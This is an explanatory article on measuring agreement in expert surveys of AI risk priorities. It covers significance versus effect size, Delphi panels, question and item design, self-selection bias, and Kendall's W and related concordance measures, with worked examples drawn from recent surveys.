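# Measuring agreement about AI risk priorities: concordance, effect size and statistical significance

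## What agreement is, and what a significance test asks

Surveys of AI risk priorities ask experts which harms on a list of possible harms from artificial intelligence matter most. The experts who answer are the respondents, who together form the panel, and each risk they judge is an item. The results do not by themselves show that the experts agree, though readers often take them that way. "Agree" has several meanings, and the p-value, a statistic that papers often report with such results, measures none of them.

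### One question from one survey

For the MIT-led study *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 AI experts to choose, from a list of 24 risks, up to three that most concerned them for 2025 to 2030. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks, which 26.8% of the experts selected.

Whether that share is large depends on what chance alone would produce. If every expert had chosen three of the 24 risks at random, any given risk would be chosen by 3/24, or 12.5%, of the panel on average, or a little less if some experts used fewer than three choices. The share in any one random panel would usually differ somewhat from 12.5%. The typical size of that difference is the standard error, which for a share p and a panel of n people is √(p(1 − p)/n). With p = 0.125 and n = 272, it is 0.020, or 2 percentage points. The observed share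 is 14.3 points above 12.5%, which is about seven standard errors.

(The 272 is probably too high. Two risks in the published results tie at 21.6%, and no whole number of people out of 272 gives 21.6%: 58 people make 21.3% and 59 make 21.7%. The only panel size up to 272 that reproduces all five of the top percentages is 213, with 57 people choosing weapons and cyberattacks. On 213 answers the standard error is 2.3 points and the distance from chance is a bit over six standard errors. The arithmetic below uses 213.)

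Weapons and cyberattacks gets attention because it came top, not because anyone singled it out in advance, and some risk would come top even if everyone chose blindly. With 213 respondents choosing blindly from 24 risks, the most-chosen risk would typically be picked by around 17% of them. The real figure is also well above that, so blind choice is not a serious explanation of these answers.

Yet 156 of the 213 experts, or 73%, left weapons and cyberattacks out of their three, and no other risk was chosen more often. Saeri and colleagues rightly concluded that the experts showed "dispersion rather than consensus".

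A result far from chance does not necessarily show agreement. Two of the 213 experts drawn at random give the same answer about this risk, both choosing it or both leaving it out, 61% of the time. Two blind respondents would match 78% of the time, with both leaving it out in 77% of pairs and both choosing it in 1 to 2%. If only joint choices count, the experts agree more often than chance, because 7% of real pairs both chose the risk, against under 2% of blind pairs. Whether the data show more or less agreement than chance therefore depends on what counts as agreeing, and the six standard errors do not determine which definition matters to a reader.

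### What the test compares

A significance test starts from a null hypothesis, a specific model that the tester tries to find evidence against. Often it is a model with no effect, such as no difference between two groups. In the example, it is blind choice. The p-value is the probability, if that model were true, of data at least as extreme as the data observed. *The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016) gives essentially this definition on behalf of the American Statistical Association. If panels of 213 chose blindly, a risk named in advance would receive 57 or more choices less than once in ten million tries. This tiny p-value is strong evidence against blind choice, but hardly anyone would have believed that AI experts choose blindly.

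A p-value measures neither the probability that the null hypothesis is true nor the size of an effect. Wasserstein and Lazar point out that any effect, however tiny, can give a small p-value if the sample is large enough, and that a large effect can give a high p-value if the sample is small. They also warn against treating a cut-off such as p < 0.05, the usual threshold for "statistically significant", as the line between true and false conclusions.

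The size of a result is reported separately, as an effect size. Here it could be the 14.3 percentage points by which the observed share exceeds the blind share. For someone who wants to know how widely experts share the concern, the observed share itself, 26.8%, is more useful. Either figure should come with a confidence interval, a range of values compatible with the data, allowing for sampling error. The usual 95% interval is calculated by a method that would include the true value in about 95 of 100 repeated samples. For a panel of this size, it extends roughly two standard errors either side of the estimate.

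All three numbers appear together in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026), a study in which experts rated AI responses on mental-health topics. Disagreement, measured as the average distance of ratings from their centre, was 0.598 points for responses about suicide and 0.461 for responses about ADHD. The effect size is the gap of 0.137 points, with a 95% interval from 0.024 to 0.256 and a p-value of 0.022. The gap is probably real, but its size is very uncertain and could be close to zero or nearly double the estimate. The paper also reports a further test with p = 0.018 as "ruling out chance variation". This overstates the result, because a gap at least that large would still turn up about 18 times in 1,000 if there were no true difference.

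### Why a bigger panel does not mean a closer one

Much of the confusion comes from two quantities with similar names. The standard deviation describes people: it is, roughly, how far a typical respondent's answer lies from the panel's average. (Exactly, it is the square root of the average squared distance.) The standard error describes the average itself, and how much it would wobble if the survey ran again with different respondents drawn the same way. The link between them is short:

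standard error = standard deviation / √n

We can score each expert 1 for choosing weapons and cyberattacks and 0 for leaving it out. Since 26.8% of the experts chose it, the standard deviation is √(0.268 × 0.732) = 0.44, or 44 percentage points. We can now keep the same division of opinion and change only the number of people asked.

| Panel size | Left the risk out | Standard deviation | Standard error | 95% confidence interval | Standard errors above blind choice |
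|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 73% | 44 points | 6.3 points | 15% to 39% | 3 |
| 213 | 73% | 44 points | 3.0 points | 21% to 33% | 6 |
| 1,000 | 73% | 44 points | 1.4 points | 24% to 30% | 14 |
| 10,000 | 73% | 44 points | 0.4 points | 26% to 28% | 43 |

The standard error for 213 people is 3.0 points here because a confidence interval uses the observed share to calculate it. The earlier figure of 2.3 points came from the significance test, which uses the 12.5% share assumed under the null hypothesis. The last column uses the test's standard error.

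Going down the table, the interval narrows and the distance from chance grows from 3 standard errors to 43, but the level of agreement stays the same. A survey of 10,000 would establish beyond reasonable doubt that about a quarter of experts choose this risk and about three quarters don't. The intervals account for random sampling error, but not for any differences between the experts who answered and those who didn't.

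### Five questions that pass for one

"Do the experts agree?" can mean at least five things. Do respondents give similar answers to the same item? Do they rank the items in the same order? How precisely does the survey estimate the average? How certain is each respondent? Is the panel right? A favorable answer to one of these questions does not imply a favorable answer to the others, as small invented panels can show.

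Similar answers and shared order are different things, though many readers would treat them as one. Suppose two respondents rate the severity of three risks from 0 to 100. If one gives 50, 51 and 52 and the other gives 52, 51 and 50, they are never more than two points apart, but their orders are exact opposites. If they instead give 10, 20, 30 and 70, 80, 90, they are 60 points apart on every risk but rank the three identically, so Kendall's W, a standard measure of shared order, takes its maximum value of 1. In what follows, "agreement" means closeness of answers to the same item, and "concordance" means shared order. A funder deciding what to pay for first mostly needs concordance, while a regulator asking whether a risk exceeds some tolerable level needs agreement on the rating itself.

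Of these, precision is most often mistaken for consensus in print. If half of 1,000 respondents rate a risk 0 and the other half rate it 100, the average is 50, with a 95% interval of about 47 to 53, even though every respondent is 50 points away from that average. A panel of four who answer 55, 58, 62 and 65 clearly agree more, but because the panel is so small, the interval for their average runs from about 53 to 67, more than twice as wide. Published intervals can be misread in the same way. Saeri and colleagues report an average probability of 21.5% that dangerous AI capabilities cause catastrophic harm by 2030, with an interval of 16.9% to 26.4%. That interval describes only the average. It doesn't mean that most of the experts gave answers between 17% and 26%, and the same paper reports that they differed sharply over how much probability to assign to catastrophe.

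Agreement among respondents is different from the certainty of each one. For severity, the MIT study had each expert spread 100 points over five levels from negligible to catastrophic, which lets a person express doubt. If every expert puts 50 points on negligible and 50 on catastrophic, their answers are identical, but each expert is uncertain. If half the experts instead put all 100 points on negligible and the other half put all 100 on catastrophic, each expert is certain, but the panel is as divided as it can be. The averaged distribution is the same in both cases, so we can't tell shared doubt from confident disagreement using the average alone.

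No statistic computed from a panel's answers alone can show whether the panel is right. People who trained in the same places and read the same papers can agree closely and be wrong together. A divided panel can also have an accurate average. If the true value in the split panel above were 50, the average would be exactly right even though every respondent was far off. Saeri and colleagues describe their panel averages as summaries of expert belief, not calibrated real-world frequencies ("calibrated" meaning that things given a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time), and note that they recruited specialists in AI risk, not forecasters with a track record. However, the first takeaway on the study's public web page, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, states that 18 of the 24 risks "carry ≥10% probability of catastrophic outcomes" over the next five years, and only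 the next sentence adds that this is what experts judged. A reader who stops at the first sentence would mistake a measure of the panel's beliefs for a forecast about the world.

### Who wants the ranking, and what a Delphi study is

People want rankings of AI risks because governments cannot regulate against every risk at once, laboratories cannot test their models for all of them, and funders cannot pay for research on all of them. The MIT study's list of 24 risks condenses 1,725 that researchers had collected from 74 earlier frameworks. According to Saeri and colleagues' summary of standard risk-management guidance, organisations should triage risks and put effort where likelihood and impact together are greatest. Many AI risks have few past events to count, so decision-makers turn to judgement. Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the MIT study, and the panel, according to MIT, included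 policymakers from national governments and staff of the Korean and UK AI safety institutes. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) proposes such a survey for diplomacy, covering AI experts in the United States and China, as a step towards agreed conditions for continuing AI development. The paper predicts many contradictory answers and no clear majority at first, but expresses hope for unexpected common ground within and across the two countries.

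Many of these panels, including the MIT one, are Delphi studies. A Delphi study is a survey in several rounds. Respondents answer anonymously, the organisers send back a summary of the group's answers (often with the reasons people gave), and respondents may then revise their own. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American policy institute, developed the method in the 1950s. According to *The Ecological System of Innovation* (2021), they wanted the most reliable consensus they could get from a group of experts. Anonymity keeps a famous or forceful member from swaying the rest. *Forecasting* (2020), a broad review of forecasting methods, cites evidence that Delphi groups can forecast more accurately than unstructured ones, though they cost more and some respondents drop out between rounds. In the MIT study, 214 of the 272 respondents finished all three rounds.

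People use the method for different purposes. *BARD* (2020), which describes a related technique for group reasoning, notes that the process tends to raise consensus but treats better answers as the more basic aim. In a variant called the Policy Delphi, the organisers recruit people who are likely to differ, because they want to bring out as many positions as possible rather than reach consensus, as *The Future of Space Activities and Preservation on Mars* (2023) explains. The difference between these aims matters when interpreting a panel's convergence. A respondent may move towards the middle of the group in round two because of a good argument, deference to the majority or tiredness. Any of these makes the answers more similar, but only a good argument gives any reason to think the panel is now closer to the truth.

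## Choosing the question, the items and the panel

Whether two people appear to agree can depend on what the survey asks them, even if their opinions don't change. Suppose two respondents hold these views on the severity of five AI risks, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| | Weapons | Misinformation | Job losses | Bias | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondent A | 90 | 88 | 40 | 35 | 30 |
| Respondent B | 58 | 60 | 20 | 15 | 10 |

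They disagree if the survey asks for the single greatest worry, but agree completely if it asks for the top two. Their full rankings differ only by a swap at the top, which gives a Kendall's W of 0.95, close to the maximum of 1. Their ratings are 24 points apart on average. All four results are correct, so whoever designs the survey has to decide which kind of agreement matters before writing the question. An analyst can turn ratings into a ranking afterwards, and a ranking into a top two, but can't recover a ranking from a top two or ratings from a ranking.

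### What each answer format can show

| Format | Agreement it can reveal | What it hides | Statistics it permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate each risk | Closeness on each item; also shared order, if ratings differ enough | Priorities, when most items get similar scores | Spread of ratings per item; kappa or alpha |
| Rank all risks | Shared order | Whether any risk is serious, and how large the gaps are | Kendall's W |
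| Pick the top few | Overlap in top priorities | All differences among the risks left out | Share choosing each item; average overlap between two respondents' lists |
| Best-worst choices | Shared order across a long list | Whether any risk is serious | Times chosen as worst risk minus times chosen as least bad |
| Give probabilities | Closeness of estimates for a defined event | How much the respondent cares about the event | Median and spread of the estimates |
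| Open text | Which concerns come to mind unprompted | Every concern the respondent did not write down | Share of answers under each category |

(Kappa and alpha compare the agreement or disagreement in a set of ratings with what chance would produce.)

Ratings are the easiest format to answer. *Rethinking AI Literacy Education in Higher Education* (2026), for instance, had participants rate their concern about 12 kinds of AI risk from 1 to 5. But a respondent can give every risk a 5, and people use scales differently, so one person's 4 may express the same concern as another's 3.

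Ranking removes both problems by forcing choices, but the work grows quickly with the number of items. A full ranking of 24 risks settles 276 pairwise comparisons, and few people have a considered view on whether a risk belongs in 13th or 14th place. Kendall's W gives disagreement in the middle ranks the same weight as disagreement at the top.

Picking a top three is much less work, but a risk just outside everyone's top three gets the same score, zero, as a risk that nobody cares about. The format can also change the order of the risks. In the MIT study, Saeri and colleagues found that weapons and cyberattacks came first when experts picked up to three risks, but third when they rated severity. Overreliance on AI came eighth by picks and 20th by severity. The two results are compatible, because a risk can concern many people by being likely or neglected, even if it is not among the most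 destructive.

In a best-worst question, the respondent sees perhaps four risks at a time and marks the most and least worrying, which settles five of the six possible comparisons among them. Eighteen screens would show each of 24 risks three times. The resulting order is usually more reliable than a long ranking but, like a ranking, it doesn't show whether even the top risk is worth worrying about.

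Probabilities put every respondent on the same scale, provided the question defines the event and gives a deadline. But they measure how likely respondents think a risk is, not how strongly they would prioritize it. Someone who gives extinction a 5% chance may want far more done about it than someone who gives it 20%. Open-text questions let respondents answer most freely but require the most judgment from the analyst. If two people sort the answers into categories, a kappa measures how consistently they sorted them, which is easy to mistake for agreement among the respondents.

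### Broad, overlapping and vague items

A list of risks can make respondents seem to agree or disagree more than they do. Broad items tend to overstate agreement. The list in *Rethinking AI Literacy Education in Higher Education* includes both "General AI risks" and "Autonomous weapons". Two people who are very concerned about general AI risks may be worried about different things, such as job losses and armed drones. The study paired its risks with concrete scenarios, including one about drones for autonomous weapons, but it had none for general AI risks.

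Overlapping items tend to do the opposite. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that two of their risks, dangerous capabilities and weapons and cyberattacks, "overlap in practice", and that an AI helping to make a bioweapon could belong in both. Suppose 40 of 100 respondents fear this most, and 30 fear false information most. If each may choose only one item and the 40 split evenly between the two that fit, false information wins with 30 votes to 20 and 20, even though more respondents fear an AI helping to make a bioweapon.

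Vague wording can make agreement look higher or lower than it is. Half of the AI researchers in a University College London (UCL) survey, discussed below, agreed that artificial general intelligence is inevitable, and a quarter disagreed. The survey did not define the term, so some of those who agreed probably had different things in mind, and some of those who disagreed with each other may have expected the same future. The MIT study had a more visible problem with its item on the welfare of AI systems. None of the ten kinds of harm on its severity scale covered harm to an AI, so the researchers told experts to adapt the column for human and civil rights. Several experts noted that their ratings reflected uncertainty about the framing rather than a judgement of the risk, and the researchers left the item out of their main figure.

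Differently worded questions on the same subject can get different answers, even when each question is clear. Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, compared five national polls from 2026, each with its own wording. The share of American adults who thought AI was moving too fast or should slow down ranged from 55% to 77%. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues found that the share of AI researchers who gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction ranged from 38% to 51%, depending on the wording. An easy precaution is to have a few test respondents think aloud while they answer, which shows how they interpret each item.

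### How 3% became "only 3% worry"

Researchers who ask an open question don't need a list of items in advance, but they have to sort the answers into categories afterwards to count them. For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at UCL asked AI researchers in the summer of 2024, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They sorted the 3,718 answers by hand into 51 categories, placing some answers in two or three. The published percentages add up to about 137%, so the average answer went into 1.4 categories. Existential risk, which they describe as fear of catastrophic or irreversible harm from advanced AI, accounted for 3.4% of answers (rounded to 3% in the abstract), or about 126 people.

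The researchers had good reasons to ask an open question. Most earlier surveys of AI researchers had asked for predictions, such as the probability that AI causes human extinction, and respondents who think that is the wrong question have no good way to object. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in one such survey after reading its questions. He told Scientific American, for *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of them took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". An open question steers people less, and the UCL respondents raised concerns that a list of risks might have omitted, such as hype (5.1%) and the public's misunderstanding of AI (5.4%). Karanam, the co-author who did most of the sorting, defends the answers in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat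 of AI?* as a picture of what researchers currently see as risks, not as forecasts. The answers are good evidence for the paper's claim that researchers' concerns are diverse.

Counts of respondents' greatest worries can't show how many researchers worry about existential risk. Imagine 100 respondents, three of whom name it as their greatest worry. The other 97 might all rank it a close second, or might all think it nonsense, and the survey would report 3% either way. The figure is only the minimum share who are worried. Some of the actual respondents who named another risk clearly aren't worried about this one, including one whose published answer, under malicious use, expressly dismisses fears of rogue AI, but the others weren't asked about it.

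The largest category, malicious use, had only 10.6% of answers, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). Existential risk's 3.4% share doesn't show that hardly any researchers worry about it. By the same reasoning, hardly any would worry about privacy (4.0%), and about nine in ten would be untroubled by misinformation.

Another question in the same survey provides a check on that reading. Respondents saw a list of ways AI could negatively affect people's lives and ticked those they thought applied. According to Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025), 77% ticked misinformation and fake news, almost nine times the share who had named misinformation as their one worry. The use of personal data without consent got 65%, against 4.0% for privacy in the open answers. However, ticking an item takes little effort and shows only that the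 respondent thinks the harm is possible. The share of these researchers who are seriously worried about misinformation is probably between 9% and 77%, and neither question narrows that range. We also can't assume the same ratio for existential risk, since one may be a common second worry and the other not.

The 3.4% also depends on how the researchers divided the categories. They counted "alignment and control", meaning worries about whether AI will follow human values and stay under human control, separately at 4.0%. Since an answer could go into both categories, the two together cover between 4.0% and 7.4% of answers. At 7.4%, the combined category would come fourth, ahead of jobs. Adding three related categories (advanced AI, safety and human disempowerment) would raise the maximum to 12.0%, above malicious use. But a fair comparison would also merge the categories about how people use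 AI. O'Donovan and colleagues report that nearly 25% of answers mentioned at least one of malicious use, misuse, overuse and uncritical use. Some of these categories are also hard to separate. An answer about a powerful tool "in the wrong hands" was filed under misuse, which they define as incorrect or inappropriate use, though it would fit malicious use at least as well. Karanam acknowledges that subjective judgement shaped the categories and that "misuse" can be a catch-all.

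The paper mostly words the result carefully, as the share who were "most worried" about existential risk, but that qualification is easily lost. In the headline of Karanam's own article, the question of whether AI researchers are concerned about the existential threat is followed by "Our survey suggests not". In the text, though, Karanam writes that the 3% "doesn't tell the full story" and points to the larger group worried about control. The small news site Intelligibberish went further with the headline *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse*, which is not what the survey found. The subtitle correctly refers to a top concern, and the article notes that a person can take catastrophic risk seriously while ranking it well below misinformation.

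Asking directly about concern gives very different numbers. In Severin Field's survey of 111 AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), 78% agreed that technical AI researchers "should be concerned about catastrophic risks". That statement is easy to agree with, and "catastrophic" covers more than extinction, so 78% is no better than 3% as an estimate of how many are worried. Both kinds of result can hold for one group. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of Americans were concerned about a potential threat to human survival, but Americans were much more worried about people using AI to harm others. Finding out how many researchers worry about existential risk requires asking each of them about it, preferably with a scale that separates mild from serious concern.

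### Who was invited and who answered

A survey's sampling frame is the list of people from which the organisers choose whom to invite. No list of all AI researchers exists, so O'Donovan and colleagues built one from 43,325 papers posted between January 2020 and February 2024 on arXiv, a website where researchers share papers, often before peer review. The papers had 165,226 authors, including scientists who apply AI in other fields and social scientists who study it. The organisers emailed 99,516 randomly selected authors, sent two reminders and offered no payment.

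| Stage | People | Share of those invited |
|---|---|---|
| Invited | 99,516 | 100% |
| Started the survey | 7,595 | 7.6% |
| Completed it | 5,318 | 5.3% |
| Included in the analysis | 4,260 | 4.3% |
| Answered the open question | 3,718 | 3.7% |

The paper reports a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the survey. It cites a recognised definition that includes partly completed surveys, but the results come from 4,260 people, which is a rate of 4.3%. The analysis used only completed surveys from people who had ticked the consent box, so it left out 1,058 completed surveys. The *FAQ* from AI Impacts, which runs a competing survey of AI researchers, gives the UCL rate as 4% and compares it with 15% for its own 2023 survey. UCL's rate is lower on every row of the table, but a reader who saw 7.6% in one place and 4% in another could easily think one of them was a mistake.

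A low response rate biases a result only if there is self-selection, meaning that the decision to answer is related to the opinions the survey measures. Dietterich's refusal is one example. O'Donovan and colleagues assume some self-selection in their own survey, since people who like answering such questions are unlikely to be typical of the field. Whether this raised or lowered the 3.4% is unknown. Without any assumption about the people who did not answer, the data show only that between 0.1% and 96% of those invited would have named existential risk. Nobody believes either extreme, but a narrower range depends on assuming that non-respondents resemble respondents, not on the number of answers.

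More invitations do not help, as a short calculation shows. Let a share s of the researchers in the frame hold some opinion. Of these, a fraction a respond to the survey, and of everyone else, a fraction b respond. The share of respondents who hold the opinion is then, on average,

s × a / (s × a + (1 − s) × b)

This formula does not include the number of people invited. Suppose that 20% of those invited hold the opinion, and that 8% of those who hold it respond, compared with 4% of those who don't. About 33% of respondents will then hold the opinion, however many people are invited. With 1,000 invitations and 48 respondents, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 20% to 47%, which just includes the true value. With 100,000 invitations and 4,800 respondents, the interval narrows to between 32% and 35%, which excludes the true value.

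*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on an extreme example of a self-selected panel, the audience at a Harvard University event about existential risk from AI. Before the event, the audience gave a median probability of around 50% that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. AI researchers had given a median of 5% on the question from which the organisers adapted theirs. People who attend such an event are likely to be more worried than most, but the organisers list other differences too: they had added a qualification to the question, offered ranges instead of a free number, and asked more than two years later.

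Researchers can limit self-selection, or at least check for it. AI Impacts paid its respondents and described the survey in its invitation only as being about the future of AI progress, so that people with strong views on risk would have less reason to join or stay away. It also looked up public details of many non-respondents and found that women had participated at about two-thirds of the overall rate. In a further check, it found that respondents who had hardly thought about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median estimate of extinction risk as the whole sample. These checks cannot rule out a bias in a trait that nobody measured, but each makes a large bias less likely.

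The date of a survey matters as well. The UCL survey closed in July 2024, before the first reasoning models (systems trained to work through a problem at length before answering). Four in ten of its respondents said that AI should not be developed as quickly as possible. In *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, Sandle (November 2026) reported on a newer survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. Opinion may well have shifted in between, but the questions and the panels also differed, so we cannot measure the shift by comparing the two figures.

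### When respondents rate only the risks they know

Few experts know all 24 risks on a list equally well. In the MIT study, Saeri and colleagues had experts rate only the risks within their expertise. This keeps out guesses from people who know nothing about a risk such as bioweapons, but it leaves gaps in the table of ratings and means that each risk has, in effect, its own panel.

When different panels rate different risks, the result can be a ranking that no respondent holds. Suppose that half the experts are severe raters who would give every risk a 4 out of 5, and half are lenient raters who would give every risk a 2. None of them thinks risk A is worse than risk B. If 30 severe and 10 lenient raters know risk A and rate it, its average is 3.5. If 10 severe and 30 lenient raters know risk B and rate it, its average is 2.5, one point lower than risk A's.

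Real panels may differ in this way, because people often choose to work on the problems they find most serious. The ratings of each risk would then come disproportionately from people who were already worried about it. This probably wouldn't raise all scores equally, because a risk with a community of researchers devoted to it may gain more than one that people study for other reasons. The order of the risks could therefore change, whereas an equal increase would make every score too high but preserve the order.

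Gaps in the ratings do less harm when items are assigned to respondents at random. AI Impacts sent many of its questions to a randomly chosen fraction of respondents, so the people who answered each question differed from the rest only by chance. But random assignment reduces precision and leaves few people who have rated any given pair of risks. If each of 200 respondents rates six of 24 risks at random, every risk gets about 50 ratings, but only about 11 people rate both of any two risks and so show directly which one they consider worse.

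Missing ratings also restrict the choice of statistic. Kendall's W in its standard form needs every respondent to rank every item. Krippendorff's alpha can handle missing ratings, but it does not correct for why they are missing. To get both expert ratings and a sound ranking, a survey can have everyone rate a few common risks, which shows who rates severely and who rates leniently, and let respondents add the risks they know best. The survey report should give the number of raters for each risk and, when two risks have similar ratings, compare them among the people who rated both.

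## Measuring agreement on the order of priorities

Kendall's W, or the coefficient of concordance, is the usual measure of how closely respondents' rankings agree when a survey collects full rankings. It runs from 0 to 1, but random answers don't give exactly 0, and panels with very different opinions can have the same W.

### Calculating W from rank sums

Suppose four respondents rank four risks from 1 (most important) to 4.

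| | Risk A | Risk B | Risk C | Risk D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondent 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Respondent 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Respondent 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Respondent 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Rank sum | 8 | 9 | 10 | 13 |

When respondents agree on the order, the rank sums are far apart because some risks get low ranks from everyone and others get high ranks. Disagreement moves the sums towards their mean, which is 10 here, because high and low ranks offset each other. The spread is measured by S, the sum of the squared differences between each rank sum and the mean. Here, S = 4 + 1 + 0 + 9 = 14.

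W is S divided by the largest value S could take. If all m respondents put the k items in the same order, the rank sums would be m, 2m, 3m and so on up to km, and S would be m²(k³ − k)/12. So

W = 12S / (m²(k³ − k))

For four respondents and four risks the largest possible S is 80, which gives W = 14/80 = 0.175.

Respondents who consider two risks equal give them the same average rank, such as 2.5 each for a tie between second and third place. Ties reduce the largest possible S, so the formula needs a correction, which Legendre (2005), in *Species Associations*, gives as

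W = 12S / (m²(k³ − k) − mT)

T is the sum of t³ − t over every group of t tied items in every respondent's ranking. The correction matters most when an analyst turns ratings into rankings. For 24 risks rated on a five-point scale, the correction raises W by only about 4% if every respondent spreads the risks evenly over the scale, but by about a quarter if every respondent gives twelve risks a 5, ten a 4 and two a 3.

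### The average correlation between two respondents

Spearman's correlation compares two rankings at a time. It is 1 for identical orders, −1 for opposite orders and 0 on average for unrelated ones. Without ties, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (k(k² − 1))

where d is the difference between the two ranks of an item. Respondents 1 and 2 differ by one rank on A and by one on B, so Σd² = 2 and ρ = 0.8. The six pairs in the example have correlations of 0.8, 0.8, 0.4, −1, −0.8 and −0.8, which average −0.1. Two respondents picked at random therefore lean slightly towards opposite orders, even though W is positive.

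To see why, put the correlations in a four-by-four table with the respondents along both sides. W is the average of all 16 entries, including the four on the diagonal, where each respondent meets themselves and the correlation is always 1. The other 12 entries contain each pair twice and add up to −1.2, so W = (4 − 1.2)/16 = 0.175. Taking out the diagonal gives the average correlation between different respondents:

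average ρ = (mW − 1) / (m − 1)

(With ties, this is only approximate.)

The diagonal keeps W above zero in small panels even when nobody agrees. Random rankings have an average correlation of 0, which corresponds to a W of 1/m. Four respondents ranking at random would get 0.25 on average, so 0.175 is lower than chance. Two respondents would get 0.5 by chance, which is why the pair in the previous section who swapped their top two risks out of five had a W of 0.95 but a correlation of 0.9. With 200 respondents, chance gives 0.005, and the difference between W and the average correlation hardly matters. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models keep the same order on a scale of cultural values when the questions change. It compared their W with values from randomly shuffled rankings, which accounts for the agreement expected by chance.

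Spearman's formula needs ranks, but people sometimes apply it to ratings. Kalaian and Kasim (2012), in *Terminating Sequential Delphi Survey Data Collection*, compare six experts' ratings of one item in two rounds of a Delphi study. They use the differences between the raw ratings and get a correlation of 0.77. Converting the ratings to ranks first, with ties handled properly, gives 0.63.

### How far one dissenter can move W

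Without respondent 4, the rank sums are 4, 6, 8 and 12, S is 35, and W rises from 0.175 to 0.78. The average correlation rises from −0.1 to 0.67. The other three respondents mostly agree on the order, but including respondent 4 brings the panel's agreement below the level expected by chance.

The effect of one dissenter shrinks as the panel grows. If everyone gives the same order except one respondent who reverses it, the dissenter cancels out one other person, and W = (1 − 2/m)². W is then 0.25 for a panel of four, 0.64 for ten, 0.81 for 20 and 0.96 for 100. Many Delphi panels have between ten and 30 members, so one person can still change W a good deal.

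Legendre shows how to look for such a respondent. The paper treats four species of mite as "judges" that rank ten sites near a bog lake by how many of each species were found there. W was 0.44. Three of the species had pairwise correlations between 0.56 and 0.84, but the fourth had an average correlation of −0.17 with the other three. Leaving it out would raise W to about 0.78. To test each judge's contribution, Legendre shuffled that judge's ranks thousands of times, kept the others fixed, and counted how often W was at least as high as the real value. This happened 71% of the time for the fourth species, compared with 0.5% for the species closest to the rest.

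A respondent who reverses the majority's order and one who answers at random can both get a high p-value from this test, because it only detects positive agreement. Their average correlations with the other respondents distinguish them, and the R function documented in vegandevs' *Kendall coefficient of concordance* reports these for each respondent. Respondent 4 in the example averages −0.87, which is an almost perfect reversal. Such a reversal may just mean that the respondent read the scale backwards and gave their greatest worry a 4, which the organisers can ask about. If the respondent meant the ranking, the organisers should keep it and report W with and without it.

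### Different panels with the same W

W is exactly 0 when all the rank sums are equal. This happens when half the panel ranks the risks in one order and the other half in the reverse order. Each respondent then agrees completely with almost half of the others, but differing opinions "destructively interfere", as *How should we aggregate ratings?* (2024) puts it. Random responses also give a W near 0 in a large panel, and a policymaker would want to know whether the responses are random or the panel is split into two opposed camps. CBU statistics Wiki's *FAQ/avsp*, a help page for researchers, is therefore wrong to advise that when W is 0 the responses "may be regarded as essentially random".

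Unequal camps are just as hard to recognise from W. If a share f of the panel ranks the risks in one order and everyone else ranks them in reverse, W = (2f − 1)². A W of 0.49 could therefore come from a panel split 85% to 15% between opposite rankings, or from one in which all respondents agree moderately with each other. A histogram of the correlations between pairs of respondents separates these cases. Two opposite camps produce only correlations of 1 and −1, while about 95% of the correlations between random rankings of 24 risks fall between −0.4 and 0.4.

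W can also mislead because it gives all ranks equal weight. Suppose every member of a large panel ranks the same three of 24 risks first, second and third, and puts the other 21 in random order. W is only 0.33, even though the panel agrees completely on its top three priorities. Now suppose respondents agree on which 12 risks belong in the top half, but each respondent orders the risks within each half at random. W is 0.75, although pairs of respondents share on average fewer than one of their top three risks, and 38% of pairs share none.

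### Measures for pairs of risks and for the top of the list

The Kendall tau distance is the number of pairs of items that two respondents put in opposite orders. For k items, it runs from 0 to k(k − 1)/2, and dividing by that maximum gives the share of pairs on which the respondents disagree. In the four-person example, two respondents disagree on average about 56% of the pairs of risks, compared with 50% if they ranked at random. Without respondent 4, the figure is 22%. Like W, the measure weights all parts of the list equally, so its main advantage over W is that it is easier to understand.

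*Comparing Top k Lists* (Fagin, Kumar and Sivakumar, 2003) extends Kendall's tau distance to surveys that collect only each respondent's top few items. Suppose one respondent lists weapons, misinformation and job losses, in that order, and another lists misinformation, bias and privacy. A listed risk counts as ranking above an unlisted one. Of the ten pairs among these five risks, the respondents then agree on three and disagree on five. For the other two pairs (weapons and job losses, bias and privacy), one respondent lists both risks and the other lists neither, so we can't tell whether they agree. The analyst chooses a penalty for such pairs. A penalty of 0 is optimistic because it treats them as agreements. A neutral penalty of ½ counts each as half a disagreement, which gives a distance of 6 out of 10.

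Top-k overlap is simpler still. It is the number of items that two respondents' top-k lists share. An analyst can compute the average over all pairs of respondents from each item's total. If cᵢ of the m respondents have item i in their top k, the average overlap is the sum of cᵢ(cᵢ − 1) over all items, divided by m(m − 1). *From Benchmarks to the Bench* (2026), a study of drug screening, notes that the overlap expected by chance is k²/N for N items. For three picks out of 24, that is 0.38 items, and about two-thirds of pairs who pick at random share none. When ties cross the cut-off, the same study divides the remaining places equally among the tied items. With k = 3, if a respondent gives two risks a 5 and four risks a 4, each of the four counts as a quarter of a pick.

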